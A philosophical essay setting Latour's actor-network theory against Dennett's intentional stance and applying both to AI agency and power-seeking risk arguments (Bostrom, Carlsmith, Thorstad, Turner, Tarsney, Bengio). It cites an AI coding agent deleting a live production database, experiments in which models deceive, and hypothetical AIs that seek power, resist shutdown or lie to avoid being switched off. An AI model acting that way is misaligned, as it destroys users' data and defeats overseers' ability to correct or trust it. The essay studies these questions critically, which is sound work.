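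The PocketOS deletion shows how these claims differ. The access token made a difference, so it acted in Latour's sense. Cursor's agent could delete a live database only because of how several companies had set up a token, an API and some backups, which fits Callon and Law's claim. Crane asked the agent for an explanation, which nobody would think of asking the token for.

### The door-closer

Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, argued that sociologists had overlooked much of what holds a society together because they counted only people. He used the example of a handwritten note left on the door of a Paris centre for the history of science one freezing February day. Someone had written that the "groom", an automatic door-closer, was on strike, and begged people for God's sake to keep the door closed.

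Latour proposed finding out what a thing does by imagining what people or other things would have to do if it were missing. Without hinges, anyone entering the building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then brick it up again to keep out the cold. Hinges reduce this work to a gentle push. He calls this transfer of work "delegation".

Hinges do not make visitors shut the door behind them. The centre could train every visitor to do so, or hire a porter and train only him, but a porter costs money and may fall asleep. A strong spring needs no supervision, but it slams the door, so regular visitors learn to keep their distance from one another while newcomers get bloody noses. A hydraulic piston closes the door slowly, using energy stored from each visitor's push, but Latour's small nephews and his grandmother could not push hard enough to get in. Latour calls the behaviour that a device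 imposes on its users "prescription". Each of these solutions takes some work away from people and gives them other work.

Latour calls anything that acts, human or not, an actant. He reserves "actor" for whatever people describe as the source of the action, and the two can differ. For example, a sixteenth-century meat roaster in the kitchen of an old hospital in Beaune, his home town, has a little mechanical man who smiles and moves his head as he turns a handle. A heavy stone powers the spit after someone winds up the mechanism with a much bigger handle. As a child, Latour had seen his father do the winding, but he and his family still liked to believe that the little man was turning the spit.

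### The speed bump and the gun

A university could slow down traffic on its campus with a sign, a police officer or a speed bump, which the French call a sleeping policeman. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, Latour (1999) describes how the bump changes drivers' reasons for slowing down. A driver who obeys the sign slows down to avoid endangering students, while a driver who meets the bump does so to protect the car's suspension. The chancellor is satisfied either way because the cars slow down. The bump stays in place day and night after the engineers who installed it have left, and nobody can negotiate with it.

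The officer and the bump share what Latour calls a program of action, the course of action that a person, a device or a combination of them tends to carry out. He defines the term differently in the 1992 essay, as a set of written instructions that an analyst could substitute for a device, and in the 1999 chapter, as the series of goals, steps and intentions that an agent can describe in a story. *The Routledge Companion to Actor-Network Theory* (Blok, Farías and Roberts, 2020) gives the example of a hotel manager who wants guests to return their keys, and whose program conflicts with the "anti-program" of guests who keep them. A reader can easily treat what a spring does as if it were something the spring wants, as the manager wants the keys. Latour encourages this when he writes that nonhuman agents can have goals, though he adds that engineers prefer to call them functions.

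The idea of an anti-program is still useful. Latour compares studying a mechanism by itself to watching only half the court during a tennis match. His car normally would not start until he fastened his seat belt, and it flashed a light and sounded an alarm if he tried to start it unbelted. He got so annoyed that he had a mechanic disconnect the sensor. Engineers then came up with a belt that straps the driver in automatically when the door closes. Anyone who looked only at the belt would wonder why it was so complicated.

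Latour makes a stronger claim with the example of a gun. Gun-control campaigners say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association replies that people kill people. Latour thinks both sides wrongly assume that the person and the gun have fixed characters before they meet. Suppose an angry person wants to hurt an enemy but is not strong enough, and so picks up a gun. The gun may only make the plan more efficient, as the Association holds, or it may take over completely, as a crude version of the opposite view holds. Latour thinks a third outcome is more common, in which a new goal appears. A person who only wanted to injure someone now wants to kill. He calls this drift of goals "translation", a notion he had used in *On Technical Mediation* (Latour, 1994) to give activity back to objects.

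Latour concludes that neither people nor guns kill, and that "responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants". The example does not support this. A jury could accept that holding a gun changed what a man wanted and still convict the man alone. It might also want to hear about the dealer who sold him the gun, but it would not hold the gun responsible. Latour has given a good reason to include the gun in the explanation, but to show that it shares responsibility he needs a further argument about who can answer for what.

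### Actions have to leave traces

Latour accepts that hinges and speed bumps can act, but he argues in *Second Source of Uncertainty* (Latour, 2005) that something which changes nothing, leaves no trace and enters no account is not an agency. He was criticizing sociologists who explain what people do by social forces that nobody can observe. In his view, anyone who says that a hidden actor must be at work, and admits to having no proof, is offering a conspiracy theory.

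The rule sets a strict standard of evidence but places few limits on what kinds of things can act. If a pilgrim says that the Virgin Mary called her to a monastery, Latour wants the sociologist to resist for as long as possible replacing the Virgin with something more respectable, such as a delusion. The pilgrim did board a train despite everything that tied her to home, but her journey is equally good evidence of the Virgin's call and of her own devotion. The rule excludes agencies that do nothing, but it doesn't help us choose between two that would leave the same trace. Someone reading the log of an AI agent's commands has the same difficulty, because the log may fit both a goal and a crude habit.

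Latour also distinguishes what acts, which he calls the actant, from its figure, the form in which people describe it. For example, people may say that imperialism strives for unilateralism, or that the United States, its president, or a number of army officers and political advisers wish to withdraw from the United Nations. Latour regards these as four figures for the same actant, none more concrete or abstract than the others. This is one reason he rejects the idea that descriptions come in levels.

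The claim that anything that makes a difference acts is so permissive that it makes more sense as advice to researchers than as a theory of what exists. Latour (1999) himself says in *On recalling ANT* that actor-network theory is more a method than an alternative social theory, and jokes that one of the things wrong with it is the word "theory". As advice, the claim means that an investigator should not rule anything out too early. An accident investigator who followed it after the PocketOS deletion would rightly have written down the token, the missing confirmation step and the location of the backups.

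### From a bump on a screen to a pulsar

Investigators also have to get from a list of events to a thing with abilities. In his Yale lecture *How Better to Register the Agency of Things*, Latour (2014) describes how they do this. In a laboratory, a pad of cotton absorbs water. Later, people call it hydrophilic cotton and expect it to absorb water. Latour calls what the cotton did in the laboratory a performance and the property they now expect it to have a competence.

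His main example is a discovery that was recorded by chance on tape. On January 16, 1969, a few astronomers pointed a telescope at a source of radio pulses in the Crab Nebula to see whether it also gave off pulses of light. A spike began to grow on their screen, in the middle of the period where it ought to be. One of them said that it couldn't be. They agreed that they would know after another reading, and when the spike came back in the same place, they were sure. In their published paper they reported an optical pulsar, an object that had existed long before them and had caused everything they saw.

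Latour accepts this step, which he thinks scholars in every field take all the time, but he objects when people forget that they took it. The name begins as a summary of what something did, and then people start to treat it as the hidden source of those actions and lose interest in the list of them. Latour wants the list to remain available to anyone who asks, which he sums up as "no agency without its performances". By this standard, a researcher who calls an AI model deceptive should give the reader a record of what the model did and in which tests.

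### Where Latour and Dennett part

Dennett could have agreed with most of the lecture, since he also inferred what a system can do from what it does. Both men applied the same method to people and machines.

Dennett also requires that the system do roughly what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do, and that an observer gain some predictive power by treating it as such an agent. Cotton meets neither requirement, because nobody predicts its behaviour better by asking what it wants. A hinge and a speed bump fail for the same reason, so they too are actants without goals. What Latour calls their program of action is what somebody built them to do, which makes it a matter for the design stance.

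Latour says that once people know a thing's competence, they can conclude what it will be able to do in the future. But he offers no way to judge which of two attributions is better. This matters in the case of the speed bump, where a considerate driver and a driver worried about the suspension look exactly alike from the chancellor's window. An observer who took the intentional stance would expect them to behave differently in a borrowed truck with excellent suspension, where only the considerate driver would have a reason to slow down.

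Latour also thinks that people who call machines "mere automatisms" are projecting just as much as people who call them "loving creatures". For him the difference is one of style, whereas Dennett thinks that whether the intentional stance works is a fact about the system. The meat roaster example supports Dennett here, because the spit keeps turning without the little man but stops without the stone. Latour knows this and calls the figure entirely passive. His own method of imagining a thing's absence shows that some stories about what is acting are better than others, whatever their style. A chatbot's name and friendly manner should be tested in the same way.

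Dennett's stances are ways for an observer to approach the same system. Latour says that he wants to register more kinds of agency in the world, and that his pluralism does not consist of several points of view on the same reality. A reconciliation that assigned the goal to one point of view and the network to another would therefore rest on terms he did not accept.

### Who gets to say what things do

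In 1992 the sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked this approach in *Epistemological Chicken*. Collins belonged to a movement that explained scientific beliefs by their social causes, and its members had worked hard to describe science without taking scientists' word for what nature is like. Collins and Yearley thought Latour and Callon were about to throw this achievement away, because anyone who treats people and things alike has to report what the things did, and must rely on scientists for that information.

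One study that Collins and Yearley criticized was Callon's account of an attempt to farm scallops in the bay of St Brieuc, in Brittany. Callon had described the scallops as partners whom the researchers needed to win over, and who in the end did not cooperate. But whether scallop larvae attach to a collector is a question in marine biology. A sociologist can repeat the biologists' answer or investigate as an amateur, and neither adds to what biologists know. The door-closer raises the same problem, since builders already know what would happen without it. Collins and Yearley concluded that the theory appears radical but returns the job of describing things to scientists and engineers.

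Callon and Latour replied in the same volume that the objection assumes the very division of labour they wanted to question, in which scientists speak for nature and sociologists speak for society. While research is under way, scientists disagree about what a thing can do. An observer can follow how they settle the matter, and with which instruments and allies, without deciding in advance who is right. On this view, the line between what people do and what things do results from this process, so nobody should assume it at the start.

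In a note to *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour addressed a narrower point, Collins's warning about the dangers of imagining what would happen if a device were missing. He admitted the dangers and said he used the method there only to sketch an approach. In practice, the analyst can often find the instructions put into words in user manuals, training sessions, market research and the workshops where engineers are still arguing about a design.

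The reply works well when there is a public dispute or good records. Crane and Abdelwahab disagreed openly about what Railway's tokens allowed, so an outsider can compare their accounts without being an engineer at either company. It works less well when insiders agree with one another or when the records are private, as many are for most commercial AI systems. The analyst then depends on what a company chooses to release, much as Collins and Yearley feared. The intentional stance partly avoids this problem, because a person can predict a chess computer's moves without seeing the program.

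### Capacities that depend on their surroundings

According to Timaite and Castelle, sociologists had long argued about whether individuals or social structures come first, and actor-network theorists moved away from this debate by treating agency, the capacity to act, as an effect of networks. Callon and Law set out this idea in a 1997 essay. Latour writes in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies." Flying takes airports, launch pads and ticket counters as well as aircraft, and he says that action in general is a property of such associations. He even says that purposeful action and intentionality belong to institutions, and that neither objects nor human beings have them by themselves.

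Latour draws on Hélène Mialet's study of how the physicist Stephen Hawking worked when he could neither speak nor gesture. To communicate a thought about a black hole, Hawking needed a speech synthesiser, instruments, nurses, helpers and translators. Without them, he would have lost most of his power to act as a physicist. The same staff and equipment around another patient, however, would not have produced Hawking's physics. The example shows that a capacity can depend on its surroundings, which few people would deny, but it gives no reason to think that the surroundings account for all of it.

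The claim has practical consequences for autonomous weapons. Timaite and Castelle quote Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber's 2016 work on these weapons as rejecting the premise that autonomy is "an intrinsic capacity of an entity". Suchman and Weber want people to study how talk and material practices join humans to machines in some places and separate them in others. An official who followed this advice would ask who chose the targets, who wrote the rules for engaging them and who could call off an attack, and would be suspicious of a manufacturer who described autonomy as a product feature.

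Someone could accept all this and still deny that a hinge is an agent. Suchman and Weber themselves want to spell out how people and machines differ, while Latour designed his vocabulary to postpone that question.

### Agency as a licence

Fabian Anicker and two colleagues proposed in 2024 that sociologists should study how people distinguish agents from non-agents, and under what conditions people begin to treat AI systems as agents, rather than ask what agency really is. The three researchers call the process by which people come to treat something as an agent the social licensing of agency, and they write that "not all entities can grant agency".

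Timaite and Castelle take up this view and add evidence from linguistic anthropology. Some languages mark someone who acts on something, such as a boy who throws a rock, differently from someone who merely falls. Anthropologists studying Samoan used such markings as clues to whom and what speakers regard as agents. People within a single culture also disagree about what seems like an agent. Anicker and a colleague had volunteers talk to ChatGPT and then fill in a questionnaire, and the chatbot seemed agent-like to some but not to others.

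There may be a right answer even when people disagree in this way. On Dennett's view, one volunteer may have understood the chatbot better than another, and a researcher could find out by asking both to predict what it would do next. The sociologists could answer that they are instead studying who gets treated as an agent, and that this treatment has consequences whether or not it is deserved.

A driving licence illustrates the relation between status and ability. The licence is a status that the authorities can grant and revoke, unlike the ability to drive. They normally grant it on evidence of that ability, but some good drivers have no licence and some bad drivers have one. Timaite and Castelle cite California's granting and revoking of permission for driverless cars as a real case of social licensing. When the state revoked a permit, it changed what a company was allowed to do on the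 road but not how well the software drove.

### What AI researchers mean by an agent

Timaite and Castelle studied what AI researchers have meant by agency since the mid-1990s. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "AI agent" and "language agent" and read the most cited works closely. They then traced each definition back to its sources and forward to later papers that cited it. They selected a few definitions they considered exemplary, including some from robotics. They did not aim for a complete classification, so we cannot judge from their study how common each view is.

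They examined the definitions with a grid based on the work of the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. The grid records whether a definition locates agency in an individual or distributes it among several people or things. It also covers two dimensions of agency, each with three elements.

| Dimension | Element | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Control | Being able to determine whether a behaviour occurs |
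| Flexibility | Composition | Being able to design one's behaviour to accomplish something |
| Flexibility | Anticipation | Being able to foresee how others will react |
| Accountability | Evaluation | Receiving praise or blame, and giving reasons on demand |
| Accountability | Entitlement | Having a right to behave in a certain way and to give reasons for it |
| Accountability | Obligation | Having a duty to behave in a certain way and to give reasons for it |

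The published grid contains six definitions, all from 1993 to 1997. All six include control and composition. Five locate agency in an individual and leave out anticipation and all three elements of accountability. The exception is the definition by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems of several agents and treated autonomy as social. On his account, an agent that benefits from another's action may have to return the favour.

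Even the five similar definitions differ in some respects. In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call an autonomous agent one that can operate successfully in many environments, given time to adapt. For the roboticist Tim Smithers, autonomous behaviour keeps evolving, so an observer cannot predict it. Successful prediction would therefore count against autonomy for Smithers, while for Dennett it is the best evidence that something is an agent. Russell and Norvig also define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment" and acting on it. The grid classifies this as an individual property, though the phrase "can be viewed" could imply an observer.

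Timaite and Castelle discuss recent work at length without putting it through the grid. They object to researchers who write of "increasing agency" or of a measurable "agenticness", and quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's view that agency is not a quantity. They also think actor-network theorists take the categories of human and nonhuman for granted and say too little about power and accountability. They cite the sociologist Monica Casper, who warned in 1994 that attributing agency to nonhumans can deflect accountability from humans. Latour's proposal to share responsibility between a gunman and his gun is a good example of her concern.

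They conclude that the common view of agency as an individual property of an AI model is incoherent, because agency means nothing without reference to social accountability. They suggest some questions for people who use AI agents. Would you blame the agent for a failure, given that current models do not keep learning from their mistakes? Can it answer for what it did, when its explanations may have little to do with what produced its output? Would you give it a gift and expect one in return? They think "agency" will become a coherent description of AI only when people or the law consistently hold such systems to account. They call it "agency washing" when a company shifts blame onto its product.

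The study supports the narrower conclusion that several influential definitions leave out accountability. Timaite and Castelle write that the definitions of the 1990s are incoherent if one takes relational accountability to be fundamental to agency, but the engineers they criticise never took it to be. Russell and Norvig wanted a word for programs that sense their surroundings and act on them, and they chose one that lawyers and sociologists were already using for something else. That is a good reason to be careful with the word. But half of the grid is flexibility, which concerns what a thing or a group can do. A system could score highly on all three elements of flexibility and on none of the elements of accountability. If Timaite and Castelle would rather not call such a system an agent, engineers can use another name, but people would still need to know what the system was likely to do.

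Timaite and Castelle's criticism of experiments on deception is more damaging because it does not depend on how anyone defines agency. In some of these experiments, researchers tell a language model that it wants a result that requires deceiving someone, and then report that the model deceived. They reply that the researchers had cast the model as an agent before the experiment began, and compare the researchers to the witch-doctors of the Azande, a Central African people, who used divination to uncover a hidden intention. The comparison is unkind, and it overlooks the value of knowing that a model can deceive on request. But such an experiment shows only that the model will pursue a goal it has just been given. To learn whether it has such a goal without being told, researchers would have to leave out the instruction.

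## What counts as a goal in arguments about AI risk

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe worry about a system that seeks power without being told to, because power would help with whatever else it is trying to do. This would be harder to stop than a language model deceiving someone on a user's instructions, since the user can change the instructions. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) is the best-known philosophical statement of this worry. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) turns it into a chain of premises about what will happen by 2070.

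The first two steps of the combined argument below come from Bostrom and the other six from Carlsmith. Italics mark every mention of a goal or, in Carlsmith's usual term, an objective.

1. Almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final *goal*, meaning something an agent values for its own sake. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Some means, such as survival and resources, would improve an agent's chances of achieving almost any final *goal*, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This is instrumental convergence.
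3. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans in pursuit of *objectives*, and understand what they could gain from power over people.
4. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
5. It will be much harder to build systems whose *objectives* never lead them to seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
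6. Some deployed systems will seek power because of problems with their *objectives*, and will do something like a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
7. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
8. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith made each premise conditional on the ones before it and arrived at a probability of about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

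Goals separate AI risk from an ordinary industrial accident. Carlsmith writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI system that does not seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it will not resist when people try to stop it.

### Summary, disposition, representation

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simple agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it in a world with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. An observer who had said during training that the agent's goal was to open chests would have described its behavior in training well but wrongly predicted its behavior in the new world.

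In the weakest sense, a goal is a summary of past behaviour, an outcome that the system has tended to bring about. In a more demanding sense, it is a disposition to bring about the outcome in new situations too, and to find another way if something blocks the usual one. People also use the word for an internal representation, a part of the system that stands for the outcome and causes the behaviour. A programmer can often point to such a part in a traditional chess program, which scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores, but researchers have to look for one in a neural network.

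The instrumental convergence argument requires a goal to be at least a disposition, because Bostrom uses the argument to predict what an agent will do in circumstances nobody has seen yet. He imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi. It cooperates with people while that gets it more decimals, but once it expects to get more by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Up to that moment, its record could be identical to that of an AI that would have gone on cooperating, so the record alone cannot justify the forecast. We also have to assume that the AI will still pursue decimals in the new situation but will stop cooperating.

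Bostrom does not insist on an internal representation. He says that an agent's motivations may need to be integrated with how it makes decisions, but he also allows for an intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire. Carlsmith is more explicit, and his view is very nearly the intentional stance. He says that a system plans if it does something close enough to choosing actions by their predicted outcomes that we can justifiably predict its behavior on that basis. He sets no conditions on its algorithm or form of representation.

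A disposition can still be too narrow for the argument. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had a tendency to win that held up well against opponents it had never met. But its model of the world covered only the board, so it could not work out that a bigger computer would help it win. This is why Carlsmith requires that a system be able to plan and also understand power. Bostrom's argument that AI systems would tend to preserve themselves also assumes a goal that extends into the future. A system that cared only about its present answer would have much less reason to preserve itself.

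The premises about flawed objectives require the objective to cause the trouble. If a trading program loses money because it misjudged a share price, Carlsmith counts the loss as unintended but not as "misaligned", since the program was trying to do what its designers wanted. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. He admits that he has no rigorous way to tell problems with objectives from other problems. One practical test is to improve the system's information. A program with the goal of earning money for its owners should then earn more, while one with the goal of embezzling should get better at it. This test doesn't require anyone to find a goal inside the program. On Dennett's view, a meaning can be a cause without being a component, so the objective could still explain the difference.

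A goal represented inside the network would be more useful evidence than behaviour alone. Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned only if no input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe would make it misbehave because of its objectives. Nobody can test every such input. If researchers found a goal represented in the network and showed that it controlled the system's behaviour, they would have some reason to expect that behaviour to continue on inputs they had not tested.

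### Goals that come too cheaply

Theorists often describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. This definition makes it very easy to have goals. If a broken robot twitches left or right at random 900 times, it perfectly maximises the function that gives a value of 1 to exactly that series of twitches and 0 to every other series.

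Any system's behaviour, from a chess grandmaster's to a doorstop's, can be described as maximising a utility function. Let π be a rule that fixes what the system does in every situation, and let h be a complete history of what happens to the system and what it does. Define u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π prescribes, and u(h) = 0 otherwise. A system that follows π then scores 1, the maximum, in every environment.

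Applying utility functions only to outcomes, and not to the system's own movements, excludes some behaviour. For example, a customer who always picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea does not fit any function that gives the three drinks different values. But the customer does fit a function whose values also depend on which drinks were on offer. A function that gives every outcome the same value fits everybody, because every choice maximises it.

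Knowing only that a system maximises a utility function does not let us predict what it will do. We cannot use a randomly twitching robot's utility function to predict which way it will twitch next, and the function gives us no reason to think the robot will seize resources to keep twitching. Carlsmith excludes such cases by requiring something close to planning. He says that randomly twitching robots, thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not qualify.

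The robot's supposed goal fails Dennett's test for a real pattern, which requires a description shorter than the data it describes. Stating the goal means listing all 900 twitches, which takes 900 bits, as many as the record of the twitches itself. By contrast, "It is trying to win" is a few words long and narrows down a chess program's moves in games that nobody has played yet. If a goal must have a short description that predicts behavior, then the claim that a system has a goal can be false and is worth making.

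People who work on AI risk use forest fires as an awkward example because fires meet many proposed definitions of agency. "It tends to spread" is a short description that predicts a fire's behavior well. Dennett's answer is that a firefighter gains nothing by adding that the fire wants to spread. Jonathan Bennett's unity condition also rules out fires, since a fire does not have a range of unrelated methods that only a purpose could bring together.

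The agent with the keys is a more serious difficulty. "It opens chests" and "it collects keys" are equally short and described much the same behaviour in training, so brevity gave no reason to prefer either. Researchers learned which description better predicted its behaviour only by changing the agent's surroundings, which would be dangerous to do with a system that might take over the world. Any forecast of what an AI would do with a real chance at great power therefore has to rest on what it did when the stakes were lower. The real-pattern criterion rules out empty goals, but it does not establish how far a genuine goal extends beyond the situations already observed.

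### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom moves in a single sentence from claiming that power would help agents achieve their goals to claiming that they are likely to pursue it. Thorstad separates the two claims, calling them Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. He says money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even Goal Pursuit is too weak for the argument, since most people want some power but very few want to rule the world. The argument needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue something to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

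The bank example depends on another ambiguity in "goal", which can mean everything an agent values or just one of the things it values. Bostrom's calculator of pi has only one goal, so anyone who knows it knows everything the calculator values. When an agent has several goals, knowing one of them tells us very little until we know how the agent weighs it against the others. The PocketOS agent may well have been trying to clear a credential mismatch, but a person deciding whether to trust it again would want to know how much else it would sacrifice to do so.

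Thorstad accepts that AI systems will have somewhat undesirable goals. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would require a system to put far too little weight on human disempowerment, or so much weight on something else that disempowerment hardly mattered. Thorstad doubts that the usual examples of training gone wrong support this claim, such as an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes and put a bucket over its head. The examples mostly involve very simple systems, and he thinks language models understand people's wishes much better. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons.

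The model's reply offers little reassurance, because it shows only that the model knows the right answer. Bostrom's hypothetical AI that calculates pi would reply the same way if it thought an honest answer would get it switched off, and Thorstad himself remarks that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us. A system's behavior when it has tools and something to gain is better evidence of its disposition.

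### Theorems about power

Because informal arguments had failed to persuade the sceptics, some researchers tried to prove that power attracts most agents. In the theorem that Thorstad examines, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in the state, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from there onwards, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. They prove that if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the first state has at least as much power as the second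 under most ways of assigning rewards to states.

In their model, an agent that is shut down stays in one state forever, so it has about as few futures as possible. A simplified case shows where the "most" comes from. If an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and we assign four different values to those states at random, shutdown gets the highest value in a quarter of the possible assignments, and the agent does better to stay on in the other three quarters.

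Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. He also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would go to Dreamland. Either this solves the problem, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as roughly equivalent, in which case the number of states doesn't reliably predict what the agent would do.

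His best objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would behave appallingly if the two numbers were swapped. But the person isn't honest by luck, because upbringing doesn't instil values at random. Training doesn't instil them at random either, although it may still go wrong.

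Thorstad had also complained in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that theorists treat an agent as wise enough to defeat humanity yet foolish enough for a simple model of reward-seeking to describe it. He drew on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. By Thorstad's account, Gallow found that such agents would tend to keep their options open, preserve their current desires and leave less to chance, but did not find that they would seek power over people.

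*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) is the best reply to the 2024 paper. It makes fewer assumptions than Turner and colleagues about what an agent values and the world it acts in. Tarsney's agent faces a series of choices and chance events that lead to a final outcome, and it maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It has more power in one position than in another if it can choose from a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney gives the agent a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance. On three of his four definitions of "larger", the agent is then more likely to choose the more powerful position.

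However, many positions cannot be ranked at all. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's chance to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where its chance is 92%. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers the second position, where it can have a 25% chance of getting it instead of 11%. Which position offers more useful power therefore depends on what the agent wants, but the argument was supposed to work without assumptions about that.

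Tarsney finds the exception in the most important case, where an agent could gain enough power to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. With that power, it would do well whatever its goals, so almost every such agent would be tempted to seek it, unless doing so required a very large sacrifice or its prospects without power already looked very good. If no one can get close to such control, as in the present human world, instrumental convergence may have little predictive value.

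Power in his sense also need not come at anyone's expense. If friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents start to disempower one another when they want different things and will not give way.

This answers Thorstad in part by showing how the mere usefulness of power could lead to its pursuit on a catastrophic scale, provided that near-total control is within reach and people are in the way. It does not answer his point about upbringing, and Tarsney says he has given no reason to think that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. He adds that even a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. But the theorems cannot establish that probability for systems that people have trained, and evidence of how those systems behave would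 help more than another proof.

### Dennett among the alignment researchers

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have been discussing Dennett for years. Some propose asking how well an observer can predict a system's behaviour by taking the intentional stance, compared with the other methods available, instead of asking whether the system really is an agent. On this view, a chatbot might count as an agent to its users but as a mechanism to an engineer who understood every step of its computation.

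Some go further and say that no fact about agency exists apart from an observer. Dennett was less of a relativist. He thought the pattern would still exist even if an engineer had a better method. The better method would not make a dangerous system safer either.

Other researchers complain that treating agency as partly a matter of perspective gives no guidance to anyone who has to decide whether to retrain a dangerous system, confine it or switch it off. They also see a gap in the reasoning. Attributing a goal to a system may have predicted its behaviour in every situation so far, but none of those situations involved human extinction. They say we need further grounds for expecting the attribution to work in one that does, such as knowledge of the mechanism, of trends across models, or of the kinds of behaviour training tends to produce.

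Defenders of the stance reply that they can require a goal attribution to predict behaviour in situations unlike those it was based on. They concede that explaining why an attribution would predict such behaviour requires further assumptions about how the system works. The critics are therefore right that the stance alone cannot support a forecast of catastrophe, but it is less fair to expect it to provide a remedy. The stance defines what counts as a goal, and researchers can use that definition to decide what to test for.

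### Building a system without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, and his colleagues treat goal-directedness as something designers can leave out. Their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), describes three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (what a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness. A system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

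They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to sort pictures by estimating probabilities as accurately as possible has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers weight one category twice as heavily as another. They say that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed either, but that developers typically make it goal-directed by training it to follow instructions and produce answers people like.

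This definition is broader than the argument from power-seeking requires. It includes, for example, a picture sorter's bias towards cats, which nobody fears will lead to a takeover. But a designer who removes every preference about the world also removes the few dangerous ones, without having to identify them in advance.

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with one component that generates theories to explain observations and another that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Given the theories, each answer has a single correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on people. Because a forecast can still affect events such as elections, they suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence. A real network would only approximate the correct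 probabilities, and they consider these errors an important subject for further research.

A user could also turn the Scientist AI into part of an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and reports back what happened. The combined system would pursue that goal even though the designers gave the model none. Bengio and colleagues want a second copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but they do not think technical safeguards will be enough, so they also call for legislation and international treaties.

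## How well attributed goals predict AI behaviour

Designers who try to build a system without goals need a way to check that it has none, and people who deploy an agent want to know which goals it will pursue. On Dennett's view, both can judge a goal attribution by how much it helps them predict the system's behaviour. They can use information theory to measure that help in bits.

### A mouse in two rooms

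Suppose a mouse makes 100 choices between left and right, 50 in a kitchen and 50 in a cellar. Before each choice, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which side gets the cheese. The mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time in the kitchen and 50% of the time in the cellar. An observer wants to send the full list of choices to a colleague who already knows where the mouse and the cheese were each time.

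An observer who doesn't mention a goal needs one bit for each choice, so the list takes 100 bits. Mentioning the room doesn't shorten it, because the mouse turns left about as often as right in both rooms. If the observer says that the mouse heads for the cheese, which it does 70% of the time overall, a good code needs 100 × H(0.7), or about 88 bits, by the formula used for Dennett's dot frames. Once the goal is included, mentioning the room does help, because giving a separate percentage for each room reduces the total to 50 × H(0.9) + 50 × H(0.5), or about 73 bits.

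The observer must also state the goal, the room and the percentages. The number of bits this takes depends on what the two people have agreed in advance. Suppose they share a list of 16 goals a mouse might have and another of 16 circumstances that might matter, such as the room or the time of day. Picking an item from either list takes 4 bits, and so does giving a percentage to the nearest ten.

| Description | Bits for the choices | Bits for the statement | Total |
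|---|---|---|---|
| No goal, no room | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Room only | 100 | 12 | 112 |
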